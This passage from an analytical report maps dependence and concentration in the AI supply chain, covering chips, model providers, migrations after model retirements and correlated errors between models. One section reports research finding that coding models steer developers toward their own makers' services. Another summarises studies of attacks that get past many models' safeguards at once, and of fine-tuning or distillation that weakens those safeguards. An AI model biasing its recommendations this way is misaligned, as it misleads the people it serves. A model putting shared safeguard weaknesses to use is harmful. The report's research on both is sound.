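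Sales in a year and the installed stock can also give different shares. Suppose a chip designer has 90% of the stock at the start of a year and makes 60% of the sales during it. If those sales add a tenth to the stock, the designer's share of the stock falls only to 87%. If the stock triples, as AI computing power did in 2025, its share falls to 70%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database doesn't subtract retired chips because old chips are such a small part of the total. Sales are therefore a good early sign of where ownership of AI chips is heading, but they don't measure who controls the computing power available today.

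### Why the steps shouldn't be averaged

Averaging the HHIs of all these steps into one score for the supply chain would be misleading because the steps can't replace one another. An accelerator needs a processor, memory and a data centre to run in. Extra memory doesn't make up for a missing processor, so the step that can deliver least limits new supply.

Suppose ten equal-sized cloud firms rent out accelerators. Two companies design the accelerators, three equal-sized companies make the memory, and a single manufacturer makes all the processors. The table shows what happens if the largest supplier at one step stops supplying and its rivals have six months to respond.

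| Step | HHI | Largest share | Rivals can add | Supply left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 0.10 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Accelerator design | 0.68 | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Memory | 0.33 | 33% | 3% | 70% |
| Processor manufacturing | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The average HHI is 0.53, equivalent to about two equal suppliers, but no new accelerators reach the cloud firms if the manufacturer stops production. If ten more cloud firms enter and all 20 are the same size, the average falls to 0.52, but the cloud firms depend on the manufacturer as much as before. With a second manufacturer that had 30% of the market and could add another 5% in six months, 35% of supply would be left if the first stopped, compared with none with only one manufacturer.

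In this example, losing the leading designer has the same effect as losing a memory maker, even though the HHI for design is twice that for memory. The other designer can expand because the manufacturer can switch to making its chips, while the remaining memory makers' factories are already full.

Gallium, a metal used in some chips, has a high HHI, but Chinese supply has possible substitutes. China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply, so the HHI by country is 0.98, almost as high as for lithography machines. But gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing ore and zinc processing could yield five times current production if plants installed equipment to recover it. That would take time and money, since cheaper Chinese gallium drove producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan out of the business, but it would be far easier than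 developing a rival to ASML's machines.

Some stoppages would also do harm sooner than others. If TSMC stopped production, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and the harm would come from lost growth in computing power. Buyers who had expected their computing power to triple again within a year would have a third of what they had planned for after a year without new chips. A developer that rents computing power could lose access to it much sooner if its cloud provider failed or refused to serve it.

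## Tracing which applications depend on which providers

An application can lose its model faster than a data centre can lose its chips, because the provider only has to stop answering requests. But the links between applications and providers are the hardest part of the supply chain to map, because requests to a closed model pass privately between the two, whereas people who upload derivatives to Hugging Face often name the parent model. Some financial firms have to keep registers of their technology suppliers, but most other companies, including the veterinary firm in the earlier example, could change providers without anyone outside noticing.

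### How much use goes through closed models

The main evidence comes from surveys and from gateways, which pass applications' requests to many providers and count the tokens. OpenRouter is one gateway, and the software companies Databricks and Vercel run others. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of business customers' tokens on Databricks' gateway rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November, which left closed models with 69.1%.

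The investment firm Menlo Ventures commissioned a survey of 400 US business decision-makers in September 2026. According to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), open models' share rose from 11% to 19% in a year. This appears to be a share of tokens, because token use grew 22.5-fold for open models and 12.1-fold for closed ones, which would raise an 11% share to 19%. Open models averaged $0.13 per million tokens and closed models $0.70. At those prices, closed models' 81% share of tokens would account for about 96% of spending on tokens. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models, but Nagle and Yue found almost the same split on OpenRouter a year earlier, according to MIT Sloan.

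Vercel's figures are very different. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending in August 2026, and heise online (2026) reports that they passed 70% of tokens in October.

| Where | When | Closed models' tokens | Closed models' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | About 80% | About 96% |
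| Menlo survey | September 2026 | 81% | About 96% |
| Databricks gateway | November 2026 | 69% | – |
| Vercel gateway | August 2026 | 44% | 86% |
| Vercel gateway | October 2026 | Under 30% | – |

Closed models account for most of the spending in every source that reports it, and most of the tokens everywhere except on Vercel. Gateway data leaves out companies that send requests directly to a provider, and gateways probably attract customers who want to try several models, so the survey and the Databricks figure are better guides to what ordinary businesses use.

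Token shares also don't show how many companies depend on a model. Agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens by November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Suppose 99 companies each send a million tokens a day to a closed model, and one company's agents send 99 million to an open one. Each model has half the tokens, but 99 of the 100 companies depend on the closed one. The gap was smaller at Vercel, where open-weight models had 29% of tokens in June 2026 but only about one in eight enterprise customers used one, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

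Revenue is concentrated among models too. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the ten largest model versions had 88% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in the median week from February 2024 to October 2026. The effective number of versions was therefore at most about 13, and the effective number of developers was probably lower because one developer may have several versions in the top ten.

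### What public code shows

Researchers read public code to identify the provider behind a particular application, since none of these totals does so. A program that calls a model usually contains the model's name and the address that receives its requests. It also has a manifest, a file listing the software packages needed to run the program.

In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face. They identified 6,089 specific package versions from manifests and another 2,773 by following those packages' own requirements. Models were harder to trace because only 2,008 of the applications had a recorded link to one.

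A manifest can also point to the wrong provider. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so an application can use OpenAI's package and send everything to DeepSeek or to a hosting firm. An analyst who counts installations of the package will overestimate dependence on OpenAI. The address to which the application sends requests is better evidence, but developers often keep it in a private settings file.

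Payment records have the opposite gap, since they identify the seller but not necessarily the model. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that 6.1% of businesses that bought AI in July 2026 paid a platform that hosts other developers' models, up from 4.5% in January. These businesses probably use open-weight models, but the data don't show which developers' models they use.

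Applications may also depend on a framework, a package of ready-made code for building agents. In *ADK Arena* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues compared the manifests of 51 Python frameworks with the packages that their code imports. They found 54 links between frameworks:

| Type of link | Number |
|---|---|
| In the manifest and in the code | 6 |
| In the code only | 40 |
| In the manifest only | 8 |

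An analyst relying on manifests would have missed the 74% of links that were undeclared. LangChain was the main hub, with 14 other frameworks depending on it, followed by LlamaIndex with ten.

Many of the undeclared links may matter little. Huang and colleagues left out imports used only in tests and examples, but a framework can include code for working with LangChain that runs only if a user asks for it. Without LangChain, only that feature fails. Five of the six fully declared links lead to LangChain, and the frameworks that declare those five links are the ones most likely to need it.

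Depending on a framework also carries different risks from depending on an API. LangChain's developers can't switch off copies that people have already installed, so the main danger is a faulty or malicious update. Only 35% of the frameworks' package requirements specified an exact version, and 25.5% set no version limit, so a new installation could pick up a bad release automatically. The most widely shared dependency is pydantic, a general package for checking data rather than an AI framework, which 38 of the 51 frameworks require.

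### When a provider withdraws a model

On 19 February 2026 Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku after 62 days' notice. Applications that still requested it by name got an error. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, used this and other retirements to find out how quickly developers react.

Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to code) whose descriptions mentioned a retired model and words such as "migrate" or "deprecated". The search found 22,555, of which 5,139 matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged that only 62% were real migrations. Kim adjusted the main results to allow for this.

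For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 97% of the 308 matching commits came after the shutdown. The week after the shutdown had 25 times as many as an average week in the previous two months. Across all the models that providers had already shut down, an estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown, with a median delay of 39 days.

The sample only partly supports Kim's description of these applications as having already started to fail. The checkers classed 40% of the late migrations as repairs to a working product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and most of the rest as tidying lists of models. Late migrations made up 82% of the total, so clear repairs were about a third of all migrations. Some of the other applications may have been out of use, or their developers may not have mentioned the failure.

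Longer notice seems to help, though perhaps less than Kim suggests, because most of the apparent benefit comes from one case. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, only 13% of migrations were late, but developers had to rewrite code, which may have made them plan ahead. Among the retirements for which Kim gives figures, the share of late migrations averaged 87%, before adjustment, for five with 60 to 76 days' notice and 77% for five with about six to eight months' notice.

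Kim also found that 94% of migrations changed the program's source code, and concluded that developers had written the model's name directly into it. This probably overstates how common the practice is, because a developer who keeps the name in a private settings file can change it without making a public commit. The data therefore leave out the applications best prepared for a migration. They also leave out abandoned applications that nobody fixed.

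The amount of work varied widely. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of six new lines of code. Those that searched a collection of documents needed 155, and those with a fine-tuned model needed 693, because the developer had to replace the fine-tuned version as well. Counting each application as one dependent does not capture this difference.

Developers rarely leave a provider when it retires a model. Among migrations that named a new model, only 8% switched to another provider, while 16% added a second one and most of the rest stayed with the first. Retirements are therefore a limited test of dependence. They test whether developers notice a warning and update a model name, usually to a replacement from the same company. A sudden outage would give no warning and could take the replacement offline too.

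### One model with many hosts

If a host drops an open-weight model such as Qwen3.8-Max, customers can move to another host. A closed model may also be available through several clouds, but its developer decides whether they can keep offering it.

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosting with data from AI Ping, a Chinese service that compares providers and routes requests between them. In the last quarter of 2025, AI Ping listed 29 providers. Of these, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 and 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. Other models had fewer hosts, and some models with many hosts had little traffic. Li and colleagues see the greatest risk in heavily used models with few hosts.

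Requests in the sample were also concentrated, with an HHI of 0.202 across the 16 groups of models, equivalent to about five equal groups. But the two largest groups, with 32.0% and 25.3% of requests, were both versions of DeepSeek. Combining them raises the HHI to about 0.36, equivalent to 2.7 equal groups. Having 23 hosts protects against losing any one host, but a fault that DeepSeek introduced in training could affect both groups at every host.

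An application may be able to use far fewer hosts than are listed for its model. Li and colleagues tested 18 providers and found that an average of 12.2 offered a given model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, but only 3.6 through one compatible with Anthropic's. Some hosts also accept shorter inputs than others. An application that sends long documents in Anthropic's format might have no alternative host, even if its model appears to have a dozen.

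Hosts may also quantize or otherwise change a model, and the study didn't check whether they all ran the same weights. Nearly 90% of the requests came from within China, so hosting elsewhere may look different. Several researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe switching hosts is worthwhile. This conflict of interest matters more for their estimates of the savings from routing than for their counts of hosts.

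### Using several providers and being able to switch

Surveys often find that companies use more than one provider. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the investment firm a16z, found that 78% of the large companies surveyed used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. According to SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks’ State of AI Agents 2026*, 83% of retail companies in Databricks' data ran two or more model families.

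The retailers chose different models for different tasks, which is a sensible way to save money but doesn't necessarily provide a backup. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 1% of the time, independently of each other. A company that uses one for customer service and the other for coding will have at least one of them down 1.99% of the time, nearly twice as often as with a single provider. A company that can send any request to either will lose service only 0.01% of the time, yet a survey would count both companies as having two providers.

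To switch providers, an application needs a second model that accepts its requests and does the job well enough, which the developer has to check in advance. The application also has to detect that the first provider has failed. Li and colleagues found hosts that reported success while returning an empty reply or an error message. Kim examined a tool for identifying dog breeds whose error-handling code hid the loss of the model, so the tool "always returned 'Golden Retriever'". An automatic switch wouldn't have helped there because the program didn't detect the failure.

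Some developers use an abstraction layer, which is code that lets the rest of the application work with several providers in the same way. In Kim's unadjusted data, 70% of migrations were late in applications that already had a layer, compared with 72% in those without one. Kim says that the layer makes the repair smaller, but the median number of new lines was 20 in applications with a layer and eight in those without. This doesn't show that the layer creates work, because developers of larger applications may be more likely to use one. Still, finding a layer in an application's code is only weak evidence that the application can cope with losing a model.

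Switching providers is uncommon, at least among established business customers. Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders for Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. According to BigDATAwire, only 11% had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. These customers may have been satisfied rather than stuck, so a low switching rate doesn't measure how hard it would be to leave.

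Gateway customers can switch providers much faster. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that DeepSeek had under 1% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April 2026 and was second only to Anthropic by July. Much of the change came from personal assistants, whose developers may accept a cheaper model more readily than a hospital or bank would.

The most direct way to test whether an application can switch providers is to block its main provider for an hour and check the application's answers. A company can do this for its own products, but outsiders usually can't, so a map built from public evidence should record "uses two providers" and "has tested a replacement" as separate facts. It should also record whether both providers run on the same cloud, since one failure there could disable both the main service and the backup.

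### Coding models that favour their makers

AI increasingly writes the code that creates these dependencies. In Kim's data, 43% of the matched commits listed an AI coding assistant as a co-author. If these assistants tend to choose their own makers' services, a company with a popular coding model could gain cloud customers without developers comparing the options.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 kinds of programming task that called for an outside service, such as storing files or transcribing speech. Several companies offered a suitable service for each. The test covered ten models whose makers sold such services or had close ties to a company that did, plus three control models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The paper measured bias as how often a model chose its own maker's services, minus how often the controls chose those same services.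 Subtracting the controls' rate accounts for the possibility that any model may choose a service such as Amazon's storage because it is popular.

When the models wrote code in a single answer, six of the ten showed a statistically significant bias towards their makers. Seven of them also worked as agents that built a set of ten files, and all seven then favoured their makers. These are four of the results, in percentage points:

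| Model | Maker | Single answer | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Below 0 | +16.3 |

The two Gemini models differed, so the bias can vary between models from the same company. Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably remove it.

Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google's services made up 90.3% of its choices in four later files whose tasks didn't require them. Developers often prefer to keep everything with one supplier, so Catal and colleagues compared the models with controls that had started with the same supplier. Of the five models they could compare this way, four persisted more than the controls by 30 to 47 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 2.4 points.

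The experiment measured the models' choices but did not establish their cause. For instance, makers might have trained their models on more of their own documentation without intending to steer customers. The experiment also included no Anthropic model, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

The effect on concentration depends on how many people use each coding model. If one model wrote 40% of all new connections to outside services and chose its maker's services 18.8 percentage points more often than other models would, the maker's share of new connections would rise by about 7.5 points. This assumes developers accept every choice the model makes. Most of the 20 tasks involved cloud services rather than language models, so the feedback would mainly affect the cloud layer.

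Popular frameworks may benefit from a similar effect. Huang and colleagues had AI models write agents in different frameworks without giving them the documentation. The frameworks for which this worked had a median download rank of 22nd, compared with 34th for the rest. This is probably because training data contains more examples of popular frameworks. If so, it would be harder for a newcomer to displace an established hub such as LangChain.

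### Hugging Face as a shared dependency

An application that avoids closed models may still depend on Hugging Face. The indices in the download studies don't reflect this, because they are calculated from each developer's share of downloads. Every download in the Longpre data came from Hugging Face, so the HHI by distributor is 1.

The effect of an outage on an application depends on how the application loads its model. An application that keeps a copy of the weights on its own servers can keep running. One that downloads the weights whenever a new server starts may run until it needs to restart or add servers. Applications that run on Hugging Face's computers, like the 3,859 that Ma and colleagues collected, could stop at once. That sample can't be used to estimate what proportion of all applications run there, since every application in it came from the hub.

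Deletion causes the same problem more slowly. When Runway's release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared, anyone who had saved the weights could keep using them, but programs that downloaded them from the original page needed a new source.

The intrusion of July 2026 showed that outsiders can also break into the hub's systems, and an attacker who altered a popular model's files could affect everyone who then downloaded them. A copy saved before the tampering protects against this as well. Developers can also set their software to download one exact version of a model and check that the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, matches the one they recorded earlier. Neither precaution appears in download counts or lineage records, so researchers can see that many applications use the hub but not how many could keep working without it.

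## Testing whether shared origins lead to shared failures

Analysts often use lineage graphs to identify risks that models share. The graphs can trace some of these risks, such as a tampered file that developers copy from a parent model to its child, but a model's mistakes are harder to predict from its ancestry.

### How often two models are wrong together

Suppose a veterinary practice uses two models to check prescriptions, and each is wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.10, or 1% of cases. If the models are identical, both are wrong on the same 10%, so the second model catches none of the first's errors.

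A standard formula covers the cases in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. For the practice, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The share of cases both models get wrong can't exceed the lower of the two error rates. If one model is wrong on 10% of cases and the other on 5%, both would be wrong on 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent, and on 5% at most.

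Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs of models treat the same false statement as true. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using probes, which are simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. With one type of probe, the error correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models treated as true was only slightly higher for same-family pairs (9.8% versus 8.9%), and with another type of probe it was slightly lower (8.4% versus 8.9%).

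The formula helps explain this, because joint errors also depend on accuracy. In the veterinary example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate from 10% to 8% also reduces them to 3.3%. A practice that picks a less accurate model for diversity may therefore gain nothing. Individual pairs also ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor predictor for any particular pair.

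### Which traits predict the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines which traits make two models more likely to share mistakes. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It then estimates how this rate varies with each trait, holding the others constant.

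| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if models pick wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Average for all pairs | 42% | 60% |
| Effect of same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of same architecture | +7.6 points | Not tested |
| Effect of high accuracy in both models | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

"High accuracy" here means one standard deviation above the average. The last row combines three of the study's estimates. Models of similar size also agreed more often. On Hugging Face, where most models are open-weight, a shared company or architecture mattered at least as much as a one-standard-deviation difference in accuracy. On Helm, which includes many closed models, accuracy mattered far more.

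Architecture is the closest of these traits to ancestry, but a developer can copy a published design and train it from random weights. The study didn't include data on models' parents. Adding this data from a lineage graph would let researchers test directly whether ancestry predicts shared mistakes after controlling for architecture and accuracy.

Some individual pairs do suggest a strong effect of ancestry. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, and one of them is a vision model that appears to be based on a related language model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 questions and gave the same answer on 99.87% of them, differing on only about four. This match is more surprising because Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Coincidence is very unlikely. One product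 may rely on the other, or the leaderboard may have recorded the same model's answers twice. Comparing mistakes revealed a possible link that an analyst could investigate.

The agreement rate covers only the questions that both models get wrong, so it doesn't show how often they are wrong together. Two very accurate models may have a high agreement rate but give the same wrong answer on only a few questions. The random baseline is also too low for many questions, because writers of multiple-choice tests deliberately include tempting wrong answers. Some answer keys may also contain mistakes, and capable models would then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

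### Similar behaviour across companies

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked for similar behaviour in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each model would buy or sell. Some of this trading corrects the price, as when a model buys an underpriced share. The researchers subtracted that part and calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

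Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. After accounting for capability, a shared provider made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.39 and 0.28 under two measures of capability). Ross and colleagues conclude that capable models from different companies behave more alike than weak models from the same company. They also argue that using more providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures.

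The evidence on providers is weak. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs with the same provider, which could easily fail to reveal a moderate effect. The remainders also include reasonable responses to price trends and volatility, not just mistakes.

The correlation still matters when people hope that different models' errors will cancel out. If every model's remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation is ρ, the variance of the average of N models is:

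(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Averaging more models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010, so averaging could remove at most about half of it.

Ross and colleagues also simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The three models tested, two from Anthropic and one from Google, all kept prices closer to the share's true value than random trading did. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed the stated value was 25–30% too high and told traders to use a lower figure. With this commentary, markets made up entirely of models had an average pricing error five to seven times as large as markets of random traders alone.

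The common cause here was information that every trader received, which a lineage graph doesn't record. The simulation can't show whether mixing providers would have helped, because each market contained only one kind of model.

### Shared origins or hard questions

Unrelated models can fail together because some cases are hard. Suppose 80% of prescriptions are so easy that neither of the practice's models gets them wrong, and each model is wrong on half of the rest, independently of the other. Each is wrong on 10% overall, as before, but both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. The error correlation is 0.44 even though the models are unrelated.

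Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards to allow for this. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the earlier study.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. From these estimates they predicted how often models should agree if nothing else connects them. Once they included difficulty, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some became slightly negative.

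A low correlation doesn't prove that models are independent, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the same answers it uses to measure correlation. If all the models in a pool miss a question, the method treats the question as hard, which can hide how similar the models are. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost disappeared. It reappeared as they added other companies' models, some of which correctly answered questions that all of OpenAI's models had missed.

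Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming any dependence between models. Analysts therefore can't tell from the data alone how much agreement is too much. They have to define ordinary agreement, justify that definition, and check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable definitions.

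The Hugging Face data passed a check of this kind. When the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters. These seemed to match the models' contributors, families and development methods, but didn't match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. This is good evidence that shared origins matter for open-weight models, although the researchers judged the match by looking at a plot. For Helm, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were nearly independent or so similar that the method couldn't detect the similarity.

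How to treat difficulty depends on the decision. The veterinary practice needs to know that both models fail together on 5% of prescriptions, whatever the reason. If it is considering replacing one model with an unrelated one, it also needs to know how often unrelated models fail together. If that figure is also 5%, the replacement won't reduce shared failures.

The format of a test can also create correlations. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern followed the letters when Ali reordered the answers, and it came mainly from one small Llama model. When Ali counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in every order, a marginal pattern remained, which Ali linked to the same Llama model and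 two pairs of near-duplicates.

A poorly chosen measure can have a similar effect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro describes the three as "a single oracle with noise". But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the questions resolved as yes, and two forecasters chose their probabilities independently at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. The 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share a bias.

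### Weaknesses that spread through the ecosystem

Ancestry is a better guide to security flaws in model files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes a model stored in a format that can run unwanted code when the file is opened. Developers had fine-tuned it into 24 child models, only four of which used a safer format. An investigator could use a lineage graph to find the 24 models to check.

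Fixing a parent model wouldn't automatically fix the models derived from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the host of a closed model can update it for everyone, but a fix for an open-weight model works only where downstream developers adopt it.

Derivatives also partly inherit a base model's behavioural weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite research by Tan and colleagues, who found that attacks developed against a base model worked better on its derivatives than attacks developed against unrelated models did. Derivatives inherit safeguards less reliably. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes how fine-tuning for a particular task can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and organizations may reuse the fine-tuned model without repeating the original safety training. Poor safety results for a base model are therefore a reason to worry about its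 derivatives, which may be unsafe even if the base model tests well.

Models can also share weaknesses without sharing weights. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures shared weaknesses across a pool of models. The method searches for the smallest set of attacks that gets past the safeguards of a chosen fraction of the pool, then divides the number of attacks by the number of models. For a pool of eight models, the score is 0.125 if one attack works on all of them and 1 if each model needs its own attack.

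They tested pools of models before and after distillation, which weight comparisons can't detect. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to compromise every model in a pool.

| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After further training on a Claude model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

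The original pool of eight was more resistant even relative to its size (0.68 attacks per model, compared with 0.54 for the pool of six). This fits the idea that varied origins help, although two pools are too few to show it.

In a pool of ten small models, the score for compromising 85% of the pool fell by 15% after distillation, while the models' average individual resistance fell by 5.3%. Testing each model separately would have missed much of the change. These before-and-after comparisons don't show how much of the change came from sharing a teacher, since other kinds of extra training can also weaken safeguards. The search may also miss more efficient attacks, so the true scores could be lower.

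### Whether monoculture does harm

Researchers also disagree about how harmful it is for many organizations to use the same algorithm. Most of the debate is about hiring. Kathleen Creel, Rishi Bommasani and others argue that this monoculture can exclude the same people from every opportunity. An applicant rejected by one company's algorithm can normally apply to a company with a different algorithm, but not if every company uses the same one.

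Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When the employers used different models, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model for the same job description, 75% would get none. Exclusion was only slightly higher when the different models all came from one provider than when they could come from any provider, so for these applicants the number of models mattered much more than the number of providers.

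Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that who gets a job matters most. With 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job however the companies choose. Companies with identical rankings can't all hire the same person, so each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

Critics might answer that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group, because one algorithm is more likely to be biased against the group than 90 algorithms are to all share that bias. Hedden and Raghavan point out that varied algorithms can leave people without a job even if no company ranks them last. Someone ranked second by every company will get no job if each company has a different favourite. Which system is more likely to exclude a group depends on how biased the algorithms are, and bias may be easier to find and correct in a single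 algorithm.

Creel also argues that having a person read an application is an opportunity in itself. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can provide practice or encouragement, but think it usually has little value if it doesn't lead to a job. Simulations can't settle this question because it depends on a judgement about what applicants are owed.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the information lost when companies share an algorithm. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that each company can benefit from adopting a more accurate shared algorithm even though the companies then hire worse candidates overall. Several assessments contain more information than one if their errors are at least partly independent, so Hedden and Raghavan propose combining them. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged every company's assessment chose better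 candidates than companies acting separately, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They admit that collecting all the assessments may be impractical.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning over time most compelling. If everyone shares information and chooses whatever currently looks best, a good option that starts with a run of bad luck may never be tried again. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better of two options. Many online platforms reduce this problem by deliberately showing users some options whose quality is less certain.

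The defence against the exclusion objection works best where the number of opportunities is roughly fixed, as in hiring, lending and college admissions. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. If ten veterinary apps misread the same drug abbreviation, the total number of errors isn't fixed. Each additional app can harm more animals, and a second opinion from another of the apps won't catch the mistake.

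Shared data can cause this kind of failure even when models have no common ancestor. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a small group that happens to be missing from a training sample. If the group makes up 0.1% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members. Every model trained on that sample may fail the group, and developers need more data to fix this because training more models on the same sample won't help.

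### What ancestry can predict

These results support using a lineage graph to decide what to test, but rarely to decide what the outcome will be.

| Risk | What a lineage graph can show | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or tampered file | Which derivatives may contain it | Each derivative's files |
| Weakness in the base model's safeguards | Which derivatives are more likely to have it | Each derivative, even if the base model did well |
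| The same wrong answers | Which pairs are more likely to agree | All the models on the same cases |
| Weakness from a shared teacher or dataset | Nothing, unless the graph records those links | The whole pool of models |
| Response to the same false information | Very little | The models together, in a simulation |

Knowing a model's ancestry can also help with testing. Ogawa and colleagues cite a method for finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) that works less well without the base model's weights.

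Test cases for ordinary mistakes should come from the task itself. If the veterinary practice ran both of its models on 1,000 prescriptions with known answers, it would expect about ten joint errors if the models were independent and about 50 if the joint error rate was 5%, a difference large enough to be clear from a single test.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for shared mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. They ask each model separately about two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared mistakes, because the test can't distinguish two models that accept only the false statement from two that accept only the true one.

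## Collecting the data that public records lack

A supervisor who wanted to test whether banks' AI models fail together would first need to know which models the banks use. Public datasets wouldn't help much, because contracts, API requests and internal software are private. An authority can order companies to disclose these dependencies, as the European Union already does in finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers.

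### What a bank has to record

Suppose a bank buys a customer-service assistant from a software company. The software company sends customers' questions to a model developer's API, and the developer runs its model on a rented cloud. The bank's only contract is with the software company. In its register, the bank enters the software company's identification code, the type of service, the yearly cost and the business function the service supports. If that function is critical or important, the bank also enters how hard the software company would be to replace and whether the bank has an exit plan.

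A separate table covers the supply chain. The software company has rank 1, the developer rank 2 and the cloud provider rank 3, and each subcontractor's entry names the company it serves. An authority can join these entries to follow the chain from the bank to the cloud provider, including links that no company has announced.

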